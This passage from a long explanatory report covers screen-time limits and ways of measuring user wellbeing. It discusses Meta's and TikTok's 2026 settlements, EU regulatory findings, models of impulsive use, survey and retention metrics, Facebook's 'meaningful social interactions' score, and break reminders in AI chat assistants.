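| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 60 | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 37 | 0.060 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 20 | 0.041 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Blocking mobile internet | 139 | about 0.27 SD | about 0.12 SD |
| Two-hour phone limit | 135 | about 0.4 SD | about 0.18 SD |

The minutes in the last two rows are relative to the control group. The per-hour figures are surprisingly close, but some of the agreement is probably luck. The experiments used different questionnaires, and the Facebook and Instagram rows count only time on those platforms. If the 2020 Facebook row counted total phone time, which fell by 9 minutes, the gain would be 0.40 SD per hour. The same calculation wouldn't make sense for Instagram, because total phone time hardly fell.

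The benefit may not be proportional to the time given up, either. Heavy users give up the most minutes when they leave a platform, but in the 2020 experiment, people whose use had been above the median didn't gain significantly more than those below it. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which some people gave up their phones for a week and others used them for an hour less a day. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down.

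TikTok's limit is partly meant for young teenagers, who may benefit more than adults from less use, but none of the experiments in the table tested them. Even if an hour less use improved their wellbeing by 0.2 SD, a trial of a limit that cuts use by 1.5 minutes would need about 630,000 teenagers in each group to detect the effect.

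## What changes when regulators and courts set the limits?

A binding limit reaches teenagers who would never have set one themselves, and a company can't drop it just because it lowers engagement. It is still unknown whether it leaves teenagers better off. The most important example is the agreement that ended the Oakland trial in August 2026, in which Meta promised to introduce time limits by late February 2027. TikTok settled with Alabama a month after Meta's deal. European regulators have objected that TikTok's tools don't do enough to reduce harm.

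### Meta's two hours

The agreement was a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. The judge signed it on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The terms cover users aged 13 to 17 in the states and territories that joined.

These teenagers will get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, including time on any second account that Meta detects. Meta (2026) calls this a default, while the Alabama Attorney General calls it a hard cap. Both descriptions are fair, since a parent can lift the limit but a teenager can't. The count resets at midnight, but a separate block then keeps teenagers out until 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt from both restrictions.

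Teenagers will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and further prompts when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, describes the daily-total prompts as full-screen interruptions. Leah Plunkett, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), thinks these pauses may almost matter more than the hours.

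Suppose Carla and Dev from the earlier example are 15, and the app they use for 90 minutes a day is Instagram. Neither reaches the two-hour limit. Carla uses it in one sitting and gets a prompt every 15 minutes. Dev's visits last three minutes each, so he never gets that prompt, but he does get the 60-minute pause on his twentieth visit. The night block would not help a teenage Ben who meant to be asleep by eleven but scrolled until midnight.

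Because of the exemptions, this count distinguishes between kinds of use a little better than most. An hour of messages between Ana and her father would leave her allowance untouched, while an hour of scrolling would use up half of Ben's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out another exemption, for video and audio at least 22 minutes long (EFF, 2026). A half-hour chemistry lesson therefore doesn't count, and neither does a half-hour soap opera, but ten short chemistry clips do. The exemption doesn't apply to artificially prolonged material, so the negotiators evidently expected people to pad videos to 22 minutes.

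A two-hour daily limit is fairly loose for most teenagers. In TikTok's own test, the average teenager already used the app for less than two hours a day, but the heaviest-using tenth spent more than four. If use of Meta's apps is similar, the limit would cut those teenagers' use by at least two hours a day and leave many others' use unchanged.

### The stricter terms

Meta committed to the time limit and night block for five years, and to most of the other terms for ten. If its rivals sign up, the limit and the block will also last ten years and become stricter. The block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., which would affect Ben, and the daily limit would fall to one hour per app.

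The new daily limit is stricter only for some people. A teenager who spends two hours on Instagram and never opens Facebook would lose an hour, but one who spends an hour on each would lose nothing, because the two separate hours add up to the same total as before.

About 30% of Meta's payment also depends on its rivals YouTube and TikTok introducing a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and making large payments of their own. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists Snap among those rivals too.

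Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another." The Phone Dashboard trial partly supports this, since about half the time adults saved on the limited apps went to other apps. Meta would benefit commercially if its competitors had to turn teenagers away too. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

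### Was it 51 or 52, and $17 billion or $18 billion?

Published accounts disagree about the size of the deal, mostly because of Texas. Meta announced a deal of about $18 billion with 52 attorneys general, including Texas's. According to Keller, Texas settled separately for $1 billion, which leaves 51 attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The California Attorney General also counts 51. Without Texas, the deal is worth at most about $17.1 billion, of which roughly $12 billion is guaranteed.

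EFF also arrives at 52 participants, but by a different route. It leaves out Texas and includes Guam, which isn't on Meta's list.

Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. Florida is still suing and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts", while New Mexico's attorney general called the terms weak, according to Fortune (2026). The $17 billion, spread over ten years, is about 1% of Meta's expected revenue. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) concludes that the redesign matters more than the money, provided somebody verifies what it does.

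### TikTok in Alabama and in Brussels

In its settlement with Alabama, TikTok promises changes that look similar to Meta's, in places with identical wording, but Keller calls the commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, so it has a financial reason to recommend the deal to other states. The settlement is unlikely to trigger Meta's stricter terms, because those take effect only if TikTok takes on a comparable financial obligation, and the $300 million total is far less than the roughly $5 billion Meta has at stake.

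In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective steps to reduce them. The Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. It found that the screen-time tools added little friction and were easy to dismiss, and that the parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommendations.

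TikTok rejected the findings as false and said it would challenge them. The findings are preliminary, so the company can respond before the Commission decides the case. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok's own data support the Commission's narrower point that these tools are easy to dismiss. The one-hour limit barely reduced teenagers' use, and most users swiped past the break videos.

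### What the rules count

American legislators have mostly avoided setting limits in minutes. According to IAPP, most state laws on the subject ban overnight notifications and require companies to offer voluntary time limits. Virginia went further in 2025 and passed a law setting a default limit of one hour a day on each platform for under-16s, though parents can change it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to block the law on free-speech grounds.

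According to *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General*, a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, New York's SAFE for Kids Act will require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing minors a feed based on data about them. Platforms will also need consent to send minors notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The rules apply from January 2027.

Each of these approaches puts something different in place of teenagers' wellbeing, and a company could satisfy any of them without improving it:

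| Rule | What it checks | How a company could comply without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Meta agreement | Minutes, hours of the day and interruptions | Teenagers reach the limit and move to another app |
| New York's rules | The type of feed and the hours of notifications | Teenagers scroll just as long through posts in date order |
| Digital Services Act | Whether the company's measures reduce risk | The company picks a measure of risk that makes it look good |

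The European standard comes closest to a test of whether a tool helps. A platform could meet it without any time limit by making the service safer in other ways, and could fail it even with a perfectly enforced limit. But compliance is harder to check than with a two-hour cutoff, which an auditor can verify with a test account and a clock. Someone first has to decide how to measure the risk, and a company can dispute that decision for years.

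### Does anyone have to check that the limits work?

The Meta agreement sets numerical standards for its age checks. EFF quotes the maximum share of teenagers that each method may mistake for adults:

| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, after one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, after one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own, after two years | 5% | 10% |

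If Meta used only its own method, up to 14,000 of every 100,000 users aged 16 and 17 could escape the limits in the first year without trying. The true number could be higher, because these rates exclude teenagers who trick the check. New York allows similar error rates for older teenagers (8% at age 16 and 15% at 17), but also requires methods to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around them.

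An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance with the rest of the agreement every year for five years. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, expects this to ensure that the protections "are actually effective." But Meta describes the auditor's task as checking whether it carries out the terms, as do Bansal and Hendrix. Meta would comply by cutting every teenager off Instagram at two hours, even if they all moved to YouTube.

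The auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, so it could look into effects as well. If it finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, notes that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Parents could not then judge the results for themselves.

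Arturo Bejar, the former Meta director who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to get results substantially different from those of its earlier safety tools. For a time limit, that could mean showing that teenagers sleep longer or regret their time on the app less often. Companies would probably object that they don't control how teenagers sleep, but Meta could reasonably be held to a more modest standard, such as showing that the heaviest users spend less total time across all the apps they use.

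A test of wellbeing would also be feasible for the heaviest users. If an hour less a day raises wellbeing by 0.1 SD, as roughly assumed earlier, a teenager who lost two hours a day would gain 0.2 SD. Researchers would need about 390 such teenagers in each group to detect that, compared with millions for TikTok's limit. The gain would be smaller if teenagers spent the time on other apps instead.

Finding a comparison group is harder, because the agreement covers nearly the whole country. Meta could create one by introducing the limit a few months earlier for a random group of teenagers. Once all the teenagers covered have the limit, researchers would have to rely on weaker comparisons, for example with teenagers in Florida, who may differ in other ways.

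The agreement also sets up an independent research foundation, which will receive data from consenting users. The data could help answer the question, although teenagers who agree to share it may not be typical.

### Should anyone impose limits at all?

The best argument for binding defaults is that the optional tools achieved so little. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used Take a Break while it was opt-in, and University of Georgia's *Will Meta's mega-settlement change social media?* notes that many parents never turned on the controls available to them. A legal requirement also settles the internal argument that Instagram's wellbeing team lost, because managers no longer have to justify a fall in engagement caused by a change the company has to make.

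Some critics think the agreement regulates the wrong thing. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, objects that it leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, says it relies too heavily on parental controls when the problem is algorithms designed to keep children from leaving. A critic quoted by Techopedia said the states had metered use of the product without changing the product itself.

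Teenagers will be able to switch to a feed without personalized recommendations and turn off autoplay, but both changes are opt-in. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance welcomes them as protections that young people have demanded for years. In a statement from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Peter Chapman, co-author of the review of court documents cited earlier, credits the agreement with making time limits a default but says that leaving attention-maximizing feeds on puts the burden back on young people and their parents. The record of Take a Break suggests he is right about uptake. Meta's periodic reminders about the feed option may help, but most teenagers probably won't switch.

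EFF objects to imposing time limits and scheduled pauses on users. It considers these tools useful and wants people of all ages to have them under their own control. Teenagers use social media for research and activism as well as entertainment, and some have jobs that leave them free only at odd hours. The limits also affect adults, because Meta has to assess everyone's age. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age after two weeks, it will treat them largely as a teenager, whatever age they give. The agreement caps the share of teenagers mistaken for adults, but EFF found no cap on the share of adults mistaken for teenagers, only a right to appeal.

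A teenager who wants more than two hours also has to give up some privacy. They can loosen the limit only by linking their account to a parent's, and the parent can then see how long the teenager spends on the apps, whom they are connected to and who messages them. Instagram also alerts the parent to repeated searches about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Some parents need to know about these searches, but a teenager with a hostile parent may stop searching for help.

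This arrangement could make Meta's figure for the share of young Instagram users with parental supervision misleading. If that tiny share rises after the limits arrive, Meta could present the increase as a sign that parents are more involved, when many of them may have enrolled only to lift the limit. The share of teenagers who still have the two-hour limit would be more informative.

Keller objects mainly to how these rules came about, so her objection would stand even if the limits worked well. She argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars many of the laws that states have proposed, and that settlements let states get the same results. The users affected, including children, have no real opportunity to challenge the terms. EFF adds that state officials can now enforce Meta's rules on content unsuitable for teenagers, and fears they will use this power against information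 about abortion and sexual health. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), Clay Calvert makes the general point to disappointed advocates that a settlement is a compromise in which nobody gets everything they wanted. That is true, but it doesn't answer Keller, since the teenagers weren't a party to the compromise.

EFF and the supporters of binding defaults disagree partly about how much weight to give a teenager's own choice, and evidence won't settle that. But there may be an option between a limit that anyone can dismiss and one that only a parent can lift. Participants in the Phone Dashboard trial controlled their own limits but mostly couldn't loosen them immediately, and they still used the limited apps less. A similar delay might suit 16- and 17-year-olds, though the trial tested only adults who had chosen their own limits.

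## What could be measured in place of time?

The most promising alternative to counting minutes is to ask people whether an hour of use was worth it, or whether they did what they came to do. This can separate good use from bad, which a timer can't. But few people answer, and their answers depend on how and when they are asked. Wellbeing questionnaires come closer to measuring wellbeing itself, but a change to an app rarely moves the scores enough to detect.

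### Two selves and two feeds

Companies rely on engagement partly because people's choices seem to reveal what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that this reasoning can fail even for a company that cares only about its users. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

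In their model, a reflective self and an impulsive self share control. Suppose Ben is watching short videos. Each one gives his reflective self v points until he has had enough, and nothing after that. Each also costs him W points, the value of whatever else he could be doing. After each video, there is a probability q that he still wants more. But his impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, a video hooks it, and he watches the next one without deciding anything. His reflective self can leave only after a video that fails to hook him. On average, then:

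videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to Ben = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos he wants, and the second covers those he watches after he has had enough. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so he wants ten videos per visit. The two feeds below differ only in how often a video hooks him.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a video hooks him (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
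| Videos he wants | 10 | 10 |
| Extra videos | 1 | 9 |
| Total watched | 11 | 19 |
| Net value | 9 points | 1 point |

A company that chose between the feeds by session length would pick Feed B, where Ben watches 73% more videos than on Feed A but gets a ninth of the value. If the company instead improved Feed A until he wanted 18 of the videos, he would also watch 19, but he would gain 17 points. Session length is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell whether it has helped him.

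If p rises above about 0.91, Ben loses more from a visit than he gains, and he stops opening the app. The company would see his sessions grow steadily longer until he suddenly quit.

Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when a product has no features designed to hook users. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but it may be less useful to them.

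Under the model, break prompts can also be used for measurement. A prompt lets the reflective self decide whether to stay, so it should rarely end a visit to Feed A but often end one to Feed B. If many people leave when they see a prompt, the feed was probably keeping them longer than they would have chosen on reflection. If few people leave, that is weaker evidence that they wanted to stay. Most TikTok users swiped past its break videos within five seconds, which could mean that they wanted to stay or that they never paid attention to the videos.

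The model covers Ben's case, where his reflective self decides whether to open the app. But Dev's thirty short visits a day look more like habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave to future work.

### Asking people afterward

The simplest alternative is to ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Was this video worth your time?" A user might say no even after watching a video to the end. With enough answers, a company could see how satisfaction varies with session length. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

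Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Participants had often found big differences between asking people whether they liked a post and asking whether it was good for the world. They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube responded with a scale running from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

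Ben's answer also depends on when the company asks. If it asks right after a funny video, he hasn't yet had his groggy morning. If it asks at breakfast, he can take the lost sleep into account, but he may not remember which videos he watched.

Regret is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. People who never open an app have no regrets about it, so a company could in theory eliminate regret by driving everyone away. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that outsiders survey people about regret, as a check on the company's own measurements. An outside survey can also reach people who have quit and no longer see questions in the feed.

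### Asking people beforehand

Another approach is to ask people what they intend to do and later compare it with what they did. This fits the definition of digital wellbeing as a match between intentions and behavior, and it allows for goals unrelated to time spent. Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to do so within a month. Only about a third of the goals people gave were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and less comedy.

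They then built a YouTube app with one version that opened on a search box and another that opened on recommendations. Over three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their use spent a week with each version and a week with a third that let them switch between the two. With the switchable version, people were generally more satisfied and their use better matched their goals. Counting minutes could have missed this improvement, because someone who swaps an hour of comedy for an hour of programming lessons still watches for an hour.

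Researchers can also ask about each visit separately. Bhat and colleagues describe Rabbit Hole Tracker, an app that asks people what they intend to do each time they unlock their phone and, when they lock it, whether they did it or went beyond it. Zhao and colleagues propose a tool, so far only a concept, that would ask people their intention when they open an app and intervene if they drift from it. Google's Pause Point already asks a similar question but doesn't check the answer.

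Dev would see such a question thirty times a day and soon start tapping through it. Zhao and colleagues recognize this risk and suggest varying the prompts. People can also end up doing something better than what they planned. If Ana opens her phone to check a recipe, finds a message from a friend who has just lost her job, and spends an hour replying, the software would record a failure.

Predicted use also differs from intended use, because someone who expects to waste three hours and does so has predicted accurately. The students in Bhat's study estimated their phone use each morning, revised the estimate at night and then entered the real figure. Their positive mood rose by 10%. Students whose estimates were closer reported more satisfaction and self-control, but also more stress and more difficulty sticking to their goals.

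### Predicting the answers

Few users answer surveys, so a company that wants to use the answers to choose what each person sees next has to predict what everyone else would have said. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts or videos, and several had trained models to predict the answers.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system. Facebook asks a random sample of people watching short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Judging by the answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Facebook's old rules had classed as matching someone's interests did. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%, and identified 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%. The ranking system now moves videos up or down according to the model's prediction.

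In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta counts all of these as improvements, and they may be. But Ben is still awake at midnight because the videos match his interests, and he would truthfully say that they do. Asking people about their interest can't show whether Facebook has improved Feed A or moved people to Feed B.

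The usual objection to surveys is that the answers are sparse and biased. How much the sparseness matters depends on what the answers are used for. To compare two versions of an app, a company needs only the average answer in each group, and a few thousand people can be enough. Choosing Ben's next video is much harder, because the platform has to predict his own answer. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

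Bias is harder to fix. Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, but this corrects only for traits Meta has recorded, such as age or how much someone uses the app. It can't correct for mood, and someone who feels disgusted with the last half hour may put the phone down before seeing the question. Engagement data have a similar bias, because a small share of users often produces most of the likes and comments. A survey shown at random at least gives people who rarely like or comment a chance to be included.

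### What Twitter's users said they wanted

If engagement is a good guide to what people want, people should say they prefer the posts that an engagement-based ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

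The tweets that Twitter selected expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. People said they liked the selected tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 SD, and liked the political ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. So extra time was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially in politics.

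Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by what that person had said they wanted. The resulting top ten contained less anger and partisanship, but almost entirely because people, even given time to think, didn't want tweets from the other side or tweets that attacked their own. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as before.

This result challenges the assumption that reflective answers are wiser. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's groups by race or religion rather than politics. In that study, ranking by what people said they wanted reduced the favoritism toward their own group that engagement ranking had produced. The results may differ because people want to correct a bias toward their own race but regard a bias toward their own party as a considered opinion.

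The small pool of tweets may also have limited the choice, since half of it came from the engagement ranking. When several tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues tried choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But this tie-breaking rule reflected the researchers' idea of a good feed, and the users hadn't asked for it.

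### Do people come back?

Many companies judge a change by retention, the share of people who keep using the product. In an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, defends this measure, arguing that someone who returns over months or years is probably getting something out of the product. The two-selves model also supports it, because the reflective self chooses whether to visit. A feed that lengthens sessions while driving people away is therefore probably bad.

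Long-term retention has revealed problems that short-term engagement did not. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, and the rules against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads had the biggest effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted trashy, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise after three months. In both cases, measuring for only a few weeks would have led the company to the wrong conclusion.

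But people also return to an app out of habit, or because all their friends use it. The addict in Parfit's example would have perfect retention, while someone who learns enough Spanish from an app to stop needing it would count as a lost user.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, show how measuring retention can change the question a company asks. They found that people's answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not help predict whether they would return the next day. A model predicted this correctly 78% of the time with or without the answers. So they instead asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like this, and accuracy rose to 83%. In a 14-day test, ranking videos by the predicted answers to this question raised sessions per user by 0.03% and cut "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

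The researchers take the first result as a weakness of the "worth your time" question. But one would also expect this result if many people come back the next day to things that aren't worth their time. The researchers acknowledge that a 14-day test doesn't establish longer-run value to users.

### Wellbeing scales and long comparisons

A company could also ask users directly about their wellbeing. Psychologists have tested questionnaires on mood, life satisfaction and mental health against each other and against people's circumstances. They have also developed digital flourishing scales, which ask about life online, such as whether people feel connected to others, can be themselves and stay in control of their use. These scales should respond more to a change in an app than general questionnaires do, but they may miss benefits offline, such as better sleep.

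General wellbeing depends on so many other things that one feed hardly affects the score. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures of it by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By the formula used earlier, detecting 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting 0.01 SD takes about 157,000. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works." Platforms can reduce how often strangers contact teenagers, for example, but raising teenagers' general wellbeing is very difficult. Similarly, in Instagram's test, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on general wellbeing.

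Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured several outcomes at once in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to rerank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 adults for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting posts that would appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 SD. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent rose by about 20 seconds a day on X and fell by similar amounts on Facebook and Reddit. Whether the new rankings were an improvement depends on which outcome one considers. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary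 feeds on their phones.

A feed can be improved without making it less pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month trial of a feed that limited the influence of a few extreme accounts on Bluesky, a smaller network whose users lean left. People who used it saw less toxic content, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with an engagement-based feed did.

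Companies usually test a change for only a week or two before launch. To see slower effects, they can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who go months without the change. The company still has to decide what to compare between the two groups. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the results and let independent auditors check them.

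Holdouts have two drawbacks. They can leave people with less protection, as Facebook's test of its quality rules did when it gave some people weaker protection against clickbait for two years. They also miss effects that spread between people. If a new ranking rewards angry posts, writers will produce more of them, and people in the holdout group will see those posts too, so the difference between the groups will understate the harm.

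### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The goal that Zuckerberg set Facebook in January 2018 was already an attempt to replace time with something closer to wellbeing. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, announced that it would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*). To rank posts this way, Facebook needed a number. CNN reports the points from an internal note:

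| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without comment | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words, so "Dad is home and well" and "You are wrong and stupid" would both earn 30 points. Facebook could then adjust the total for how close the two people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. An insult from a stranger would still earn 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value.

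The score rewarded posts that made people respond, and anger makes people respond. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a 2019 report found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. American politics was already bitter, so the change may not explain all of this. But a system that gives an angry emoji five times the value of a like will favor posts that make people angry, even if its designers don't intend it to.

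Facebook built the first version in just over a month, according to the same CNN report. A spokeswoman replied that it was based on substantial research, that the company had tested several versions, and that it wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. Her last point is fair, but it also suggests a problem, because Facebook was measuring a new aim with much the same clicks as before.

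Once teams had the score as a goal, it became hard to correct. An employee proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. According to a press report in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021), she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a drop in the score. By then the company was protecting the score from a change meant to serve the score's purpose, an example of Goodhart's law. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

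Facebook also checked whether the change had made people better off. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. General wellbeing was the same in both. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit was very small. The share of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating did rise by 0.5%. Facebook therefore had early evidence that the score wasn't delivering the wellbeing that had justified it, but kept using it.

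### Who decides what is good for users?

A company that stops relying on clicks has to choose another measure. If Instagram concludes that Ben would be better off asleep and makes his feed duller after eleven, it is overruling him based on a guess, which could be wrong if he works nights. Even the two-selves model involves a value judgment, since it counts only what the reflective self wants.

Surveys don't remove this problem, because someone has to choose the question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention." Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may well be right, but the users who answered didn't know they were helping to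 decide whether to do it.

Relying on engagement isn't neutral either, because it favors people's impulses. Meta acknowledges that some people like a post and then ask to see fewer similar ones. When that happens, a company has to choose which signal to follow.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute would settle such conflicts by giving most weight to what people choose for themselves in the settings, less to survey answers, and least to predictions of those choices or answers. This is the least paternalistic order, but it relies most on the evidence that covers the fewest people. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold, and platforms have tried methods such as prompts and easier-to-find controls. For everyone else, the company still has to guess what they want,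 but it can tell them what it has guessed and let them correct it.

### What should a good measure be able to do?

The simplest test of a measure is whether it distinguishes Ana's call to her father from Ben's late-night scrolling. A harder test is whether the score can rise when someone stops using the product and is better off for it. Any measure that fails the second test will eventually lead a company to keep people who ought to leave.

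| Measure | Can it tell Ana's hour from Ben's? | Can it improve when someone quits and is better off? |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | No | Yes, but also when someone quits and is worse off |
| Retention | No | No |
| Regret afterward | Yes, especially the next morning | Only if someone surveys people who have left |
| Match with intention | Yes | Only if quitting was the intention |
| Wellbeing scale | Only if such hours add up | Yes |

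A measure should also agree with other evidence of the same thing without just repeating what the company already counts. Bakhshi and colleagues checked this and found that their question about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and overlapped little with likes, shares and watch time. But they then tested whether it predicted a visit the next day. A measure of wellbeing should instead predict something like regret a month later or how well people sleep.

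The measure also has to keep tracking wellbeing once it becomes a target. Facebook's score might have looked reasonable in 2017, before people began writing posts to earn 30-point comments. To test a measure, a company can optimize for it and judge the result by another that its product teams don't control, such as an outside survey of regret, in a holdout that lasts at least a year. If the target keeps rising and the outside measure doesn't, the target no longer works as a measure of wellbeing.

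The results also need to be broken down by group, because an average can hide harm to a minority. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most people but can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

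## Which of these features have AI assistants adopted?

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have break reminders, and Claude also has a usage dashboard and quiet hours. Adults can dismiss any of the prompts. Teenagers on ChatGPT get more frequent reminders, and their parents can set hours when it is unavailable. California and New York require some chatbots to interrupt long conversations with a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. Neither company has published figures on how many people act on these features or whether they help.

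### ChatGPT's break reminder

Since August 4, 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up during long sessions. It begins "Just checking in" and includes the question "is this a good time for a break?" The user can tap "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) doesn't define a long session, and the company planned to keep adjusting when the reminders appear. Users didn't have to turn the reminders on, whereas Instagram's Take a Break was opt-in and so reached almost none of its teenage users.

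The second button, "This was helpful", is an odd way to leave, because someone who has spent two hours failing to fix a spreadsheet may want a break without having found the chat helpful. If OpenAI counted taps on that button as satisfaction, it would mix up people who were pleased with people who only wanted to stop. The announcement doesn't explain what the company does with the taps.

The idea was several months old by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that safety researchers at OpenAI suggested such a nudge after a study with MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said some colleagues doubted the study because of its size and loose design. The findings went online in March 2025, but the company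 adopted the suggestion only after reports of severe effects on some users.

Instagram managers left Take a Break off because they feared engagement would fall. At OpenAI, the reported objection was to the evidence, and it had some merit, since people in distress may simply use chatbots more. But that was a better reason to test the reminder than to set it aside. A pop-up with two buttons takes little work to build, and OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of the people in long sessions.

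### Stricter settings for teenagers

In July 2026, OpenAI made the reminders more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) again gives no interval, so the size of the change is unclear. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, the reminders also tell teenagers that they are interacting with AI.

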